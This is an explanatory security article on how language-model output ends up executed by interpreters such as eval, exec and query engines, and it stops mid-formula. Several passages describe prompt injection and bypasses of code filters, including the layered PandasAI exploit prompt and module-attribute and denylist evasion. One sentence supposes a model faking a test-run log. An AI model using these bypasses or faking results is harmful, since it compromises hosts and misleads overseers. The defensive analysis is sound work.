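# Embedded programming languages in language-model systems: how model output gets executed, and how to restrict it

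## What an embedded second language is, and how model output reaches it

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. On its own it cannot open a file, query a database or send an email. Products built on models can do these things because ordinary software around the model parses its output and acts on parts of it. That software is the host runtime, also called a harness or an agent framework.

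Most host runtimes depend on libraries that other people wrote, and some of those libraries contain interpreters. An interpreter is software that reads text in some language and carries out the instructions in it. Examples include Python's evaluator, database engines, command shells and the template engines that fill in web pages. When a system built to handle one language can reach an interpreter for another, the interpreter's language is an embedded second language. For example, SQL, the language of database queries, can be an embedded second language in a chat assistant meant to handle only English. Designers include some of these languages on purpose and inherit others without noticing.

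### From text to action

A model usually interacts with the outside world through tool calls, which are structured output that names a function and supplies its arguments. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* divides the exchange into five steps. The application sends the model a request and descriptions of the available functions, each with a schema for its arguments. The model returns a tool call. The application runs its own code with those arguments, then sends the result back to the model, and the model answers in prose, for instance by giving the temperature in Paris.

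*AI Security is a LangSec Problem* (von Hippel and Miyazono, 2025) gives an example of a typical tool call: a short record with the function name `get_weather`, a city, and a flag asking for the forecast. The lookup happens only when the host runtime parses the record, finds a function of that name and calls it. Von Hippel and Miyazono add that the function typically runs on the same server as the rest of the application, and that the popular model APIs supply no isolation by default. Tool calling was already common. At one hosting company they asked, about a third of customer requests involved it.

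Oracle's *Function Tools in OCI Generative AI* distinguishes functions that the customer's application executes from tools that the provider's platform hosts. Where a tool runs determines whose computer is at risk when something goes wrong.

### Imitated and real interpreters

The first route is imitation, in which the model predicts what a program would output without running it, so nothing outside the conversation changes. Suppose someone asks a chat model to act as a Python prompt and types `print(2 + 2)`. The model replies "4" by predicting what a Python session would show, and no Python process starts. If the next line is a command to delete a file, the reply may look exactly like a successful deletion, but the file is still there. How accurately a model can imitate running a program is a separate question, which can be measured.

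On the second route, the host runtime passes the text to a real interpreter, which deletes the file. The text may be identical on both routes, so a reader can't tell from the text alone whether it will be executed. For example, a chat window only displays a shell command, but the same command will run if a developer adds a component that sends code blocks to a terminal. The model need not change for this to happen.

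Even in a plain chat window, the user's browser can execute model output, because it interprets HTML and JavaScript. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) describes a demonstration against the chat interface of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. The model's reply contained HTML with a script, the page displayed the reply without neutralising the markup, and the browser ran the script with access to the user's session data.

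### A calculator that accepts all of Python

Language models make arithmetic mistakes, so developers often give them a calculator. A quick way to build one in Python is to pass the model's string to `eval`, a built-in function that evaluates an expression and returns its value. Real Python's *Python's eval()*, a programming tutorial, builds an interactive evaluator of maths expressions on this very function, with advice about its risks. In an assistant the steps run like this:

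1. A user asks how many hours there are in 17 weeks.
2. The model emits a tool call for a function named `calculator`, with one argument, the string `17 * 7 * 24`.
3. The host runtime parses the record, checks that the argument is a string and passes the string to `eval`.
4. Python parses the string as an expression, evaluates it and returns 2856.
5. The host runtime sends 2856 back to the model, which puts it in a sentence.

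If the string in step 2 is `len("seventeen")`, `eval` returns 9, the number of letters in the word, even though the string contains no arithmetic. The designer intended to provide a calculator but, by using `eval`, provided a Python interpreter. Python makes `len` available everywhere, along with `open`, the function that opens files.

Python's *Built-in functions*, the reference page for `eval`, warns that the function "executes arbitrary code". The same page says that hiding the dangerous function names before evaluating the string, which many programmers try first, "is not a security mechanism", because the code can still reach every built-in function. Each Python value is linked to its class, and classes are linked to one another, so an expression can follow these links from a value as harmless as an empty string to functions that the programmer never gave it.

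A calculator needs far less than this. Three rules are enough:

- An expression is a term, or several terms with plus or minus signs between them.
- A term is a factor, or several factors with multiplication or division signs between them.
- A factor is a number, an expression in brackets, or a minus sign and another factor.

A parser that follows these rules accepts `17 * 7 * 24` and rejects `len("seventeen")` at its first letter, since no rule contains a letter. The rejection comes before anything runs. The author of the parser did not have to think of `len`, or of any other function, in order to exclude it. (Python's own safer alternative, `ast.literal_eval`, is too narrow for the job: it accepts only literals, such as a number or a list of numbers, and a multiplication is not a literal.)

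The tool's schema does not by itself keep code out of the tool's input. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends typed schemas for tool calls instead of freeform strings, which is good advice if the types are narrow. The schema for the calculator above requires only a string, so it accepts any Python expression. A schema that requires one of four operation names and two numbers would not accept an expression.

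### The gap between intended and accepted language

The two calculators differ in their excess attack surface. If *I* is the set of strings the designer intended to handle and *A* is the set the interpreter accepts, the excess attack surface is everything in *A* that is not in *I*. This set is empty for the three-rule parser, but for `eval` it contains nearly all of Python's expressions.

The idea belongs to language-theoretic security, or LangSec, a line of research that began well before chat assistants. LangSec's *The View from the Tower of Babel* describes the method as treating all valid input as a formal language and the code that handles input as a recogniser for that language. Lucas, Anantharaman and Smith, in *Seventy Years of Parsing*, describe LangSec's central claim as that vulnerabilities arise from a discrepancy between the inputs a system allows and the inputs its programmer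 expected. In 2011 Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues argued in *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* that "computational power is privilege". They wanted to extend the principle of least privilege, under which each component gets only the permissions it needs, to input languages, because accepting a more powerful language than necessary gives the extra computational power to an attacker.

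No general procedure can decide what an arbitrary program in a language like Python will do, so a filter meant to block harmful programs must either rely on guesswork or forbid a great deal. *The Seven Turrets of Babel*, by Momot, Bratus and colleagues, gives the example of Elasticsearch, a search engine that let users attach scripts to their queries. After an early version let outsiders run code on the server, the developers tried to sanitise scripts written in the Groovy language. The scripts could still use reflection, a facility for finding and calling a program's own classes at run time, and outsiders got in again. Momot and colleagues think that a small language made for queries would almost certainly have avoided the problem.

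Momot and colleagues also reviewed 47 vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and estimated that LangSec design would have averted 35 of them. However, they were assessing their own method, and the estimate concerns conventional software. Von Hippel and Miyazono's work on language models is a call for research and includes no experiments. Still, the calculator involves the same mechanism, and `eval` behaves identically whether a person or a model wrote the string.

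The potential harm depends on both the size of the gap and what the process (the running program that contains the interpreter) is allowed to access. An `eval` calculator in a process with no access to files, the network or passwords can do little except waste processor time. But even a fairly small set of commands is dangerous when run from a database account with rights over every table.

The gap between the intended and accepted languages doesn't cover two situations. A code interpreter tool is meant to run whatever Python the model writes, so the two languages are the same and only limits on the process can restrict it. A string can also belong to the intended language and still be wrong. For example, a query for a customer's order history is valid even if it names the wrong customer, and a parser can't detect that mistake.

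### Interpreters inside libraries

The interpreter that runs model output is more often part of a library, chosen for some narrower purpose, than an `eval` call that developers wrote themselves and forgot. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian trace model output into database engines, template engines, XML parsers and command-running tools. Snyk, a security company, adds deserialisers and package installers in its lesson for developers, *Unexpected code execution (RCE)*.

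| Kind of interpreter | What the developer usually wants | What else it may accept |
|---|---|---|
| Expression evaluator | The value of a formula or filter | Function calls, and through them files and other programs |
| Query engine | Rows that answer a question | Commands that change or delete data |
| Template engine | Text with a few blanks to fill | Expressions that reach the objects of the program behind the template |
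| Deserialiser (rebuilds stored objects from bytes) | A saved object | In some formats, a function to call during loading |
| Utility that can start programs | A list of matching files | An option that runs another program on each match |

The last row is the easiest to overlook, because a file search doesn't appear to contain a language. The Unix utility `find` has an option that starts another program for every file it matches, so a model allowed to run `find` can, in practice, run many other programs.

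### How an outsider's text gets there

A string written by the model can be harmful because the model made a mistake or because its user intended harm. An interpreter runs an accidental deletion just as it runs a malicious one. People with no account on the system can also influence what the model writes, through prompt injection. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) defines prompt injection as occurring when "data meant only to be read is obeyed as an instruction".

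In direct prompt injection, the person typing to the model supplies the instruction. In indirect prompt injection, someone else plants it in content that the model will read on the user's behalf, such as a web page, an email or a code repository. The weakness is older than language models. Schneier, in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, compares it to the old American telephone network, where commands to the switch travelled along the same path as callers' voices, so a whistle of the right pitch could work as a command. AT&T could change the tones or try to keep them secret, but the problem was fixed only in the 1980s, when a new system moved the commands to a separate channel. A language model likewise receives its developer's instructions, the user's question and a fetched web page as one run of text.

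Text from a web page can reach the calculator's `eval` call. For example, a user asks an assistant to total the costs on a supplier's page. The page presents a long Python expression as the correct formula for the total, the model copies the expression into its tool call, and the host runtime passes it to `eval`. Whoever wrote the page never connected to the Python process and may not know which company runs it. Security researchers call a program in the model's position a confused deputy because it uses its authority on behalf of an outsider who lacks that authority.

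Snyk's lesson follows the same path further in an invented scenario. A repair agent reads a text file that a stranger attached to a support ticket. One line in the file looks like a diagnostic command but has a second command joined to its end. The agent runs the whole line, and the stranger's script copies access tokens out of the agent's environment. The script also alters a test file, so that the agent's next routine test run executes the stranger's code again.

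According to Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, the model in such cases usually passes the attacker's influence to a component that was already unsafe, rather than creating the flaw itself. They tested seven models in five scenarios where an attacker tries to make an agent send web requests from inside the server, and the models varied widely in susceptibility. Switching to a more resistant model therefore makes a successful attack less likely but leaves the unsafe component in place.

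### Remote code execution, sandboxes and allowlists

The worst outcome in these examples is remote code execution (RCE), in which an outsider runs code of their choice on someone else's machine. NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which tests AI systems for weaknesses before they go into production, lists running `eval` or similar functions on model output without enough isolation among its most serious and recurring findings. Developers often add these functions to draw plots, then extend them to calculations or database queries. The team found that attackers can still exploit a call deep in a library and behind filters, by disguising the harmful command in layers so that each filter lets it through.

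NVIDIA recommends two remedies. The first is to read the model's output for its intent and map that intent to a fixed set of permitted functions. This set is an allowlist, which names the only commands, addresses or operations that the system permits. A denylist names the forbidden ones and permits the rest, including any that its author forgot. asteval, a Python library for restricted evaluation in scientific calculators and similar applications, illustrates the difference. It evaluates a large subset of Python that leaves out features such as the import statement and classes. But it also keeps a denylist of dangerous attributes, and its developers concede that they cannot guarantee the list is complete.

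The second remedy, for systems that must run code, is a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, network addresses and system functions the code can reach. The system still accepts the same language, but code written in it can affect less.

Neither remedy limits running time. If the calculator's designer adds an exponentiation operator to the three rules, a purely arithmetic expression can run for hours. According to asteval, `8**8**8` finishes in under a second, while `9**9**9` may take more than an hour on some machines, even though the two strings are the same length. The most reliable solution asteval's developers can offer is a second process that monitors the first and kills it if it runs too long.

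## The model as interpreter: how well language models run programs in text

A running program has a state, which at its simplest is a list of its variables and their current values. *The Path Not Taken* (2026) defines an execution trace as the sequence of statements a program executes, each paired with the state at that step. For example, if a program runs `x = 7` and then `y = x + 2`, x is 7 after the first statement and y is 9 after the second. Python gets 9 by adding two numbers in memory, whereas a language model gets it by predicting what text comes next, and nothing in that process enforces the rules of Python. If the model writes that y is 8, it may keep using 8 in later steps.

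Models still often get the answer right, and researchers have built systems on this ability, measured it and trained models to improve it. Its reliability matters for security because people may be tempted to trust a model's account of what a program does instead of running the program.

### Sharing a program between Python and a model

Some problems are easy to program except for one step. Nobody knows how to write a reliable Python function that detects sarcasm, for example, but counting the sarcastic sentences afterwards is trivial. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Code*, proposed a method, dating from 2023, that splits the work. A model writes a program, and Python executes it line by line. When a line fails, the model receives the question, the earlier lines and the history of the program's state, and writes what the state should be next. Their own short example runs like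 this:

| Line | What executes it | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `answer = 0` | Python | answer is 0 |
| `answer += is_sarcastic("you don't say")` | Python fails, because no such function exists, so the model simulates the line | answer is 1 |
| `answer += 1` | Python | answer is 2 |

Before the model simulates the second line, the surrounding software gives it Python's variables as text. Afterwards, the software parses the model's text into an ordinary Python value and stores it in `answer`. On the third line, Python adds 1 to the model's predicted number exactly as it would to one it had calculated.

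With text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the time, the method scored 84 percent on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult reasoning tasks. The same model scored 72 percent when it reasoned in ordinary prose, and the average human rater scored 68 percent. The score fell to 63 percent when the model had to simulate every line itself and write out the state as it went. Python alone scored 48 percent, mainly because many of the tasks contain steps that Python cannot run, like the sarcasm step.

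Li and colleagues note that their system runs the model's code "as if they are always benign code", and that anyone deploying it would need safeguards against a maliciously prompted model. The values the model returns to Python should be trusted no more than its code.

### Following rules or recalling habits

A model can solve a problem correctly and still mispredict what a program would output for it. *Can Language Models Pretend Solvers?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) mentions the equation 2^x = 3, for which the logic solver Z3 returns "unknown", although a person can see that x is the base-two logarithm of 3. A model that answered with the logarithm would have mispredicted Z3's output.

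A correct prediction could come from applying a language's rules or from remembering what similar code usually does. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, separated the two by changing the rules. They gave each model a program in C\*, a small C-like language with whole-number variables, conditions and loops, together with a formal definition of what every statement does. A first version of the paper appeared in October 2025, so the models are from that year or earlier.

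They wrote the definition in two notations. Small-step operational semantics splits a calculation into its smallest moves, so that looking up a variable and adding two numbers are separate rules. K semantics uses fewer, coarser rules. For each notation there were two altered versions:

- **Swapped meanings.** Familiar operators trade places. The plus sign subtracts, the multiplication sign divides and "less than" means "greater than", so `7 + 2` is 5.
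- **New symbols.** Characters from the Caucasian Albanian script, which models have rarely met, replace the operators and keywords. Only the supplied rules give their meaning.

Before the main experiment, the researchers used multiple-choice questions to check that the models could read the notation. Most scored close to 100 percent, so later failures mostly come from applying the rules. The table shows the percentage of programs for which each of some of the models correctly predicted every variable's final value. It covers the 162 human-written programs, which have a median length of 19 lines, with the rules given in small-step notation.

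| Model | No rules supplied | Standard rules | Swapped meanings | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93 | 99 | 98 | 100 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 100 | 79 | 99 |
| o3-mini | 94 | 100 | 63 | 95 |
| QwQ 32B | 93 | 98 | 7 | 86 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 84 | 95 | 3 | 77 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, reasoning step by step | 75 | 77 | 2 | 48 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, answering directly | 32 | 25 | 5 | 12 |

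For most of these models, a familiar operator with a new meaning lowered scores far more than an operator they had hardly seen before, because an unknown character has no old meaning to interfere. Asking Llama to reason step by step tripled its score under standard rules but had no effect under swapped ones. The notation also matters. QwQ scored 71 percent on swapped meanings when the rules were in the coarser K form.

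Gemini 2.5 Pro is the exception, and the paper's title is too strong for it, at least on short programs. It did worse on longer ones. One test used 165 programs from a fuzzer, a tool that generates random test programs, and their median length was 794 lines. Gemini got 69 percent right under standard rules and 39 percent under swapped ones, while GPT-5-mini got 55 and 17 percent.

Thimmaiah and colleagues also tested the models on the intermediate steps of execution. In one task, the models had to list the rules that apply while a program's variables stay unchanged until the last step. With small-step rules, Gemini scored 94 percent, GPT-5-mini 80 and GPT-4o-mini 27, and swapping the operators barely changed these scores. In the K version, swapping the operators lowered o3-mini's score from 93 to 65 percent.

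The hardest task was to write the complete trace of a short program, with every rule and every intermediate state. Seven of the eleven models never succeeded. Gemini got 32 percent right under the standard small-step rules and 35 percent under each altered set. The scoring is strict, because one error makes the whole trace wrong. If a model had a 95 percent chance of getting each step right, independently of the others, it would complete a 20-step trace correctly about 36 percent of the time. But Gemini had correctly predicted the final state of 99 percent of the same programs, so for most of them it got the right result but couldn't correctly trace how the program reached it.

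Programmers often redefine operators, so swapping them in a test is less artificial than it may sound. The paper includes a Python class of a few lines in which adding 3 to 10 gives 7.

### Judging whether a program is valid

Models may be able to apply the rules correctly but lose track of the execution when writing a long trace. In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) tested an easier task in the same C\* language. Models had to predict whether a program runs successfully or stops with an error, and which rule it breaks if it stops. The researchers took 491 valid programs and made five faulty copies of each. The faults were division by zero, remainder by zero, use of an undeclared variable, and a `break` or `continue` outside any loop.

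They tested only open models. The best, DeepSeek-Qwen 32B, scored 98 percent on human-written programs under the standard small-step rules, 71 percent with swapped meanings and 88 percent with new symbols. On the fuzzer's programs, it scored 90, 57 and 57 percent, respectively. Random guessing gets about 17 percent. So the easier task raises scores a good deal under the standard rules, but they still drop when the rules are altered.

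Across all the models, though, new symbols were harder than swapped operators here, the reverse of the earlier study. The choice of errors probably explains part of this. The models' ability to spot errors involving `break` and `continue` declined most, and the new symbols replace those words while the swapped version leaves them unchanged.

On programs that a model had translated from C++, DeepSeek-Qwen 32B made 822 errors, and in 695 of them it declared a faulty program valid. That mistake is worrying in a checker, even though five of every six programs in the set are faulty, which gave the model more chances to approve a faulty program than to reject a valid one. Some of the other errors are less serious, because Marinov and colleagues marked an answer wrong if the model found the fault but cited a neighbouring rule.

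### Newer models and longer runs

Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, have improved since those experiments. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) tested models from four families without tools or code execution. It used 400 cases built from 371 Python and C++ programs, mostly solutions to programming contests. Each case has one input that makes the program run briefly and another that makes it run longer. In one case, the program loops over a string of zeros and ones that is 5 characters long in the first input and 1,002 in the second. The model must predict the final output for both inputs. For the longer run, it must also give the values of chosen variables at a point inside the loop and again just after it.

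GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning did best. It predicted 93.0 percent of final outputs on the shorter runs and 77.0 percent on the longer ones. It also predicted 65.5 percent of variable values inside the loop and 63.5 percent after it. The other models with reasoning on (GLM-5.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.8 27B) scored between 82.0 and 91.5 percent on the short runs but between 14.5 and 39.8 percent on the values after the loop. With reasoning turned down to the minimum, GPT-5.6 Sol's overall score fell from 74.8 percent to 25.2 percent.

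The Python cases compare the same program on a shorter and a longer input. Of 2,397 pairs, 528 had a right answer on the shorter input and a wrong one on the longer input, while 147 had the reverse. Chen and colleagues don't attribute the difference to length alone, since a longer input also changes the numbers involved, the path through the code and the size of the answer. They also kept only one answer per question, so the results don't show how much a model's answers vary between attempts.

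A model can predict a program's output without tracking its variables if it recognises the algorithm or finds a formula that skips the loop. This may explain why it does better on output questions than on variable questions, though the different answer format of the variable questions could also account for some of the gap. Whatever the reason, a correct output is weak evidence that the model followed the program.

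Contest programs are small and self-contained. A test closer to everyday software used 120 questions about how one routine from NetworkX, a Python library for working with networks, behaves on 30 inputs. GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning answered six correctly, or 5 percent, and the other six model settings answered none correctly. These scores are far below the earlier 93 percent, though one routine can't represent all library code.

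### Models trained on execution traces

Most models learn about execution indirectly, from code and text about code. *CWM* (Meta FAIR CodeGen Team, 2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model, Code World Model, on records of real Python runs, including more than 120 million traced functions. Each record alternates between the lines Python executed and the local variables before and after each line. Given a program and a starting point, the model can write a trace in the same form. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) extends the idea to models that respond to debugger commands, such as one to stop at a chosen line.

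The training achieves its immediate purpose of making the model better at predicting what code does. Chen and colleagues report that adding Python traces to the training of a smaller version of the model raised its score on CRUXEval, a test of predicting what short functions return, from 44.6 to 73.9 percent. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, which measures the repair of real software, hardly changed (18.6 percent before and 18.4 after).

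Meta reports that the full-size model scores 94.3 percent on CRUXEval's output questions. Rahmani (2026), in *Debugging code world models*, measured 85.0 percent. He limited each answer to about 8,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), but only 0.8 percent of programs reached that limit, so it can't explain the difference. Functions that return text were the main weakness, making up 46 percent of the test but 73 percent of the wrong answers.

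To find out why, Rahmani nested simple functions inside one another. With five levels of functions on numbers, lists and other non-text data, the model made no mistakes, though he tried only ten examples of each type. With functions on text, it was right 75 percent of the time at two levels and 25 percent at five. He attributes the errors on text to the way it is split into tokens. A model's software may turn a pair of punctuation marks into one token when they stand alone and into different tokens inside a longer string. The model may then find nothing in common between the two token sequences, even though Python finds a match by comparing characters.

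Rahmani found a different kind of error in long runs, using programs that repeatedly shuffle the values of five variables. The model's accuracy collapsed beyond 64 steps, mostly because it wrote a line that was not the program's next line and then worked out the consequences of the invented line. A working Python interpreter does not make this mistake, because it takes each instruction from the program itself. When Rahmani supplied the correct line at every step, the model still got 90 percent of the final states right after 128 steps. GPT-5 also got worse as the programs grew longer.

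### Why a simulated run is not a safety test

A human reviewer can ask a model what a suspicious script would do before running it, since a simulated run has no side effects. The answer can be useful as a first reading, but it should not determine whether the script runs.

One reason is that the measurements above don't cover what usually makes a script dangerous, which is its effect on files, passwords and other computers. The test programs calculate a result from an input that the model can see. The effect of a dangerous script often depends on things outside the script, such as what a server sends back, and the model has to guess at these. Even Meta's Python traces leave out global variables and external side effects, according to *CWM*.

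An attacker also chooses the program, so an average score over contest problems is weak evidence of how well a model judges code that someone has rewritten until the model approves it. The model reads parts of the file that Python ignores, such as comments, so an attacker can plant a comment to try to influence the verdict. A model may also recover instructions from encoded text that a surface filter passes as harmless.

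Simulating a script with a language model does not restrict what the script can do. If the host runtime later executes the script, the script has whatever access that process has. A sandbox would limit the script even if everyone had misjudged it.

The prediction becomes dangerous when software acts on it. Suppose a program in the style of Chain of Code contains the condition `if is_harmless(command)`, followed by a line that runs the command. Python has no such function, so the model supplies the answer. If it supplies "true", Python starts a real process because of one predicted word. The same thing can happen less visibly in a coding assistant, if the model writes a convincing log of a test run that never took place and a release tool treats the log as proof that the tests passed.

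The host runtime can prevent the second mistake by running the tests itself and reading the exit code, the number a process returns to signal success or failure. This doesn't work for the first mistake, because no process can supply a trustworthy value for `is_harmless`. A developer can still use the model's opinion to block a command or send it to a person for review, but permission to run it must come from a rule that the model cannot change.

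## Python evaluated by agent frameworks and serving software

Many applications run a model's Python without such a rule. Often the code that runs it is inside an agent framework the developers used. The framework calls `eval` or `exec`, a related Python function that runs whole programs instead of single expressions.

### From a question to `exec`

LangChain is a popular framework for building applications on language models. One of its functions, `create_csv_agent`, takes a data file and returns an agent that answers questions about it. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, followed the chain of calls behind this function and found `exec` at the end of it. A question to a website built this way passes through five steps:

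1. A visitor types a question about the data.
2. The framework inserts the question into a prompt template, a prepared text that asks the model for code.
3. The model returns a Python program.
4. The framework passes the program to `exec`.
5. The website displays the result.

Visitors see only a text box, but they can change the program that comes back in step 3 because their words become part of the prompt in step 2. Liu, Deng and colleagues found that framework developers often put no adequate check between steps 3 and 4. The name `create_csv_agent` also gives application developers little reason to expect a Python interpreter.

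Real frameworks have contained calculators much like the one built on `eval`. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) cites LangChain's maths component, LLMMathChain, which has an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The paper also describes a flaw in another framework, Langroid, where an attacker could induce the model to put a harmful expression into a field meant for calculations on a table. Langroid passed the field to an evaluator in pandas, a widely used Python library for tabular data, and the attacker could gain control of the machine. An attacker can also do harm without controlling the whole machine. In an example from *Generative AI Models* (2024), a visitor to a maths website phrases a problem so that the model writes code that encrypts the site's database or sends back its contents.

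### PandasAI and its filters

PandasAI is an open-source library that answers questions about data by having a model write Python or SQL. *From Prompts to Pwns* (Lynch and Harang, 2025) describes how the Python route is meant to work. A user asks for a summary of a table, the model writes a program, the library runs it on the host machine, and the user gets an answer in ordinary language. Lynch and Harang work on NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which found a serious flaw in the library while reviewing one of NVIDIA's own analytics tools.

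PandasAI tried to restrict the code, but the NVIDIA team got past its defences. According to CERT Coordination Center's *PandasAI interactive prompt function can be exploited to run arbitrary Python code* (2025), these included a ban on certain imports, lists of permitted items and protections against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions.

NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* traces the bypass to libraries that the permitted libraries imported. In Python, an imported module normally becomes an attribute of the module that imported it. Suppose a filter permits a charting library called `charts` but forbids `os`, a module that can start other programs. If the source of `charts` begins with `import os`, the generated program can reach `os` as `charts.os`. A filter that looks for imports of `os` misses this because the generated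 program never imports it.

To get such a program through its own application, the team wrote a prompt in layers. One layer satisfied a guardrail that checked the topic, and another controlled the two fields that the application extracted from each request. A third told the model that the work was already done and that it only had to return the supplied code. That code contained a bypass for the Python restrictions and an encoded operating-system command.

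In another demonstration, the team replaced the model with a few lines of Python that returned the same hostile program for every question, then asked for the five countries with the highest sales. This tests the library separately from the model and shows that a model more resistant to persuasion would not remove the flaw.

The repair took several attempts. An outside researcher publicly reported an initial issue in April 2023, and NVIDIA reported more in June 2024. The maintainers released a first repair about three weeks later. In November they confirmed that it blocked NVIDIA's original demonstration, but within five days NVIDIA sent an updated one that still worked. The flaw was assigned CVE-2024-12366 in February 2025, and INCIBE's *CVE-2024-12366* (2025) lists its severity as 9.8 out of 10.

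The maintainers eventually made three changes:

- A security setting offers a standard level, an advanced level and the option of no protection.
- A checking agent asks a language model whether the generated code is safe.
- An optional sandbox runs the code in a container, an environment separated from the rest of the application.

NVIDIA considers only the sandbox a reliable boundary, since an attacker may also be able to fool the checking agent. Liu, Deng and colleagues were more doubtful about sandboxes in 2024, because they thought conventional ones might be too large for lightweight applications and tight restrictions could break a framework's features. Those are real drawbacks, but they don't make the filter any safer. A sandbox also protects only what lies outside it, and only if it is running when the code arrives, which is why a missing container mattered in CrewAI, another agent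 framework.

### Why filters on Python source fail

A source filter checks a program before it runs, but which function a line calls can depend on values that exist only at run time. Python lets a program look up an attribute by a name stored in a string. The program can assemble that string from pieces or decode it from numbers, so the forbidden word never appears in the source. NVIDIA's demonstration with the replaced model disguised a name in this way. A filter could also forbid the lookup function, but some legitimate programs need it, and Python has other ways to reach an attribute.

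A list of permitted libraries provides less protection than it seems to, because code that can use a library can often use everything reachable from it. Pandas is large, imports many other modules, and changes between releases. To make the list safe, the maintainers of PandasAI would have to know every route from a permitted object to a dangerous function, while an attacker needs to find only one. An allowlist works much better when it names individual operations, as the three-rule calculator does.

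The filter may also run in the same process as the code it restricts. In the same demonstration, the hostile program first added an entry to a list of permitted attributes. It could do this because the list was an ordinary Python object within its reach. A check in a separate, properly isolated process can keep its rules where the generated code cannot change them.

A longer denylist still can't settle what a program will do when it runs, but it may be worth having. NVIDIA recommends filtering as an extra layer that stops opportunistic attacks, provided that nobody relies on it to stop a determined one. (Restricted Python interpreters, which carry out each operation themselves and can refuse it at that moment, are a different design.)

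### Tool arguments evaluated by a model server

An application with no code tool can still send model output to `eval`, through software that its developers may regard as infrastructure. vLLM is a program that runs a language model on a server and answers requests to it over a network. When a model writes a tool call, vLLM converts the text into a structured record. The text format differs between models, so vLLM offers a choice of parsers, including one for Qwen3-Coder, Alibaba's programming model.

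The arguments in a tool call arrive as text, so the parser has to convert them to the types the function expects, such as the characters "17" to the number 17. *CVE-2025-9141*, an analysis of the source code by the security company Miggo, locates the flaw in this conversion. When a value belonged to no standard type, the parser tried to read it as JSON, a common format for structured data, and if that failed, it passed the value to `eval`.

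The argument `17 * 7`, for example, isn't valid JSON, so if it reached this fallback, Python would calculate 119 and the parser would put 119 in the record. If the argument were a call to a dangerous function, Python would run it. A programmer might add such a fallback because models sometimes write a list or a record in Python's notation, which differs slightly from JSON.

vLLM's security advisory, reproduced in CIRCL's *GHSA-79J6-G2M3-JGFW* (2025), classes the flaw as unsafe deserialisation. It lists three conditions, which also appear in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026). The server's operator must have switched on tool calling and selected the Qwen3-Coder parser, and the parameter's type must be undefined or unknown to the parser. An authenticated user who then got the model to write code as an argument could run that code on the server.

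The parser evaluates the argument while preparing the record of the tool call, so any code in the argument runs even if the named function only looks up the weather or the application never calls that function. An application that validates every tool call it receives would check this one after the code had run. The code also runs on the machine that serves the model, which may belong to a different company from the one that runs the tools.

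According to Wiz's *CVE-2025-9141*, vLLM added the parser in July 2025, and the flaw was disclosed on 20 August, the same day a fixed version, 0.10.1.1, came out. It scores the flaw's severity at 8.8 out of 10. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9141* rates the flaw "Important" rather than critical because an attacker needs valid login credentials.

That requirement may protect less than it appears to. Each request normally includes the tool descriptions, so a user with an account can probably omit a parameter's type on purpose. The account may also belong to an application that forwards web pages or customers' messages to the model, which would allow indirect prompt injection.

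A parser that only has to rebuild a list or a number can use `ast.literal_eval` instead of `eval`, although `ast.literal_eval` was too limited for the calculator.

### Searching for paths to dangerous functions

Security researchers call flaws like these taint-style vulnerabilities, in which untrusted data enters a program at a source and reaches a dangerous function, the sink, without an adequate check. In the vLLM case, the source is the user's request and the sink is `eval`, with a language model in between.

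Liu, Deng and colleagues built LLMSmith to find such paths in frameworks. Without running the source code, it searches for chains of calls that connect a function offered to application developers with one like `exec`. It found 51 chains in 11 frameworks in about 20 seconds, with a false-positive rate of 13.7 percent.

To find applications that might be exposed, the team then searched public code for calls to the vulnerable functions. They found more by searching app markets for keywords from the descriptions of those applications. Finally, they tried to exploit the applications through prompts, using hallucination tests to rule out results that the model had only imitated.

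The final paper reports 20 vulnerabilities in the 11 frameworks, of which 19 allowed remote code execution and one allowed an attacker to read or write arbitrary files. The frameworks' developers had confirmed 17 of them. The team also tested 51 applications and successfully attacked 17, achieving remote code execution in 16 and SQL injection (the insertion of unwanted database commands) in the other. The team had picked these 51 as likely targets, so the success rate can't be generalized to all such applications. *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (2023) cites an early version of the paper, which reported 13 vulnerabilities in six frameworks.

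LLMSmith's method has difficulty with calls that a program chooses while it runs. Agents make many of these calls because they look up tools by the names the model supplies, so the source code contains no direct calls to those tools. *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with AgentFuzz, which sends prompts to a running agent and records which functions the prompts reach.

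One flaw they found was in the document search tool of a popular open-source agent. If the search text contained a certain phrase, the tool split the text at a colon and passed the second part to `eval`. The agent's code chose the tool by name, so an analysis of the source could easily miss the connection between the two. The developers have since fixed the flaw.

AgentFuzz starts from a dangerous call and works backwards through the code, collecting the names of the functions that lead to it. It gives these names to a language model, which writes a first prompt that might make the agent use them. AgentFuzz then runs the prompt and gives it a score:

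*F* = α*S* + β*D* − *P*

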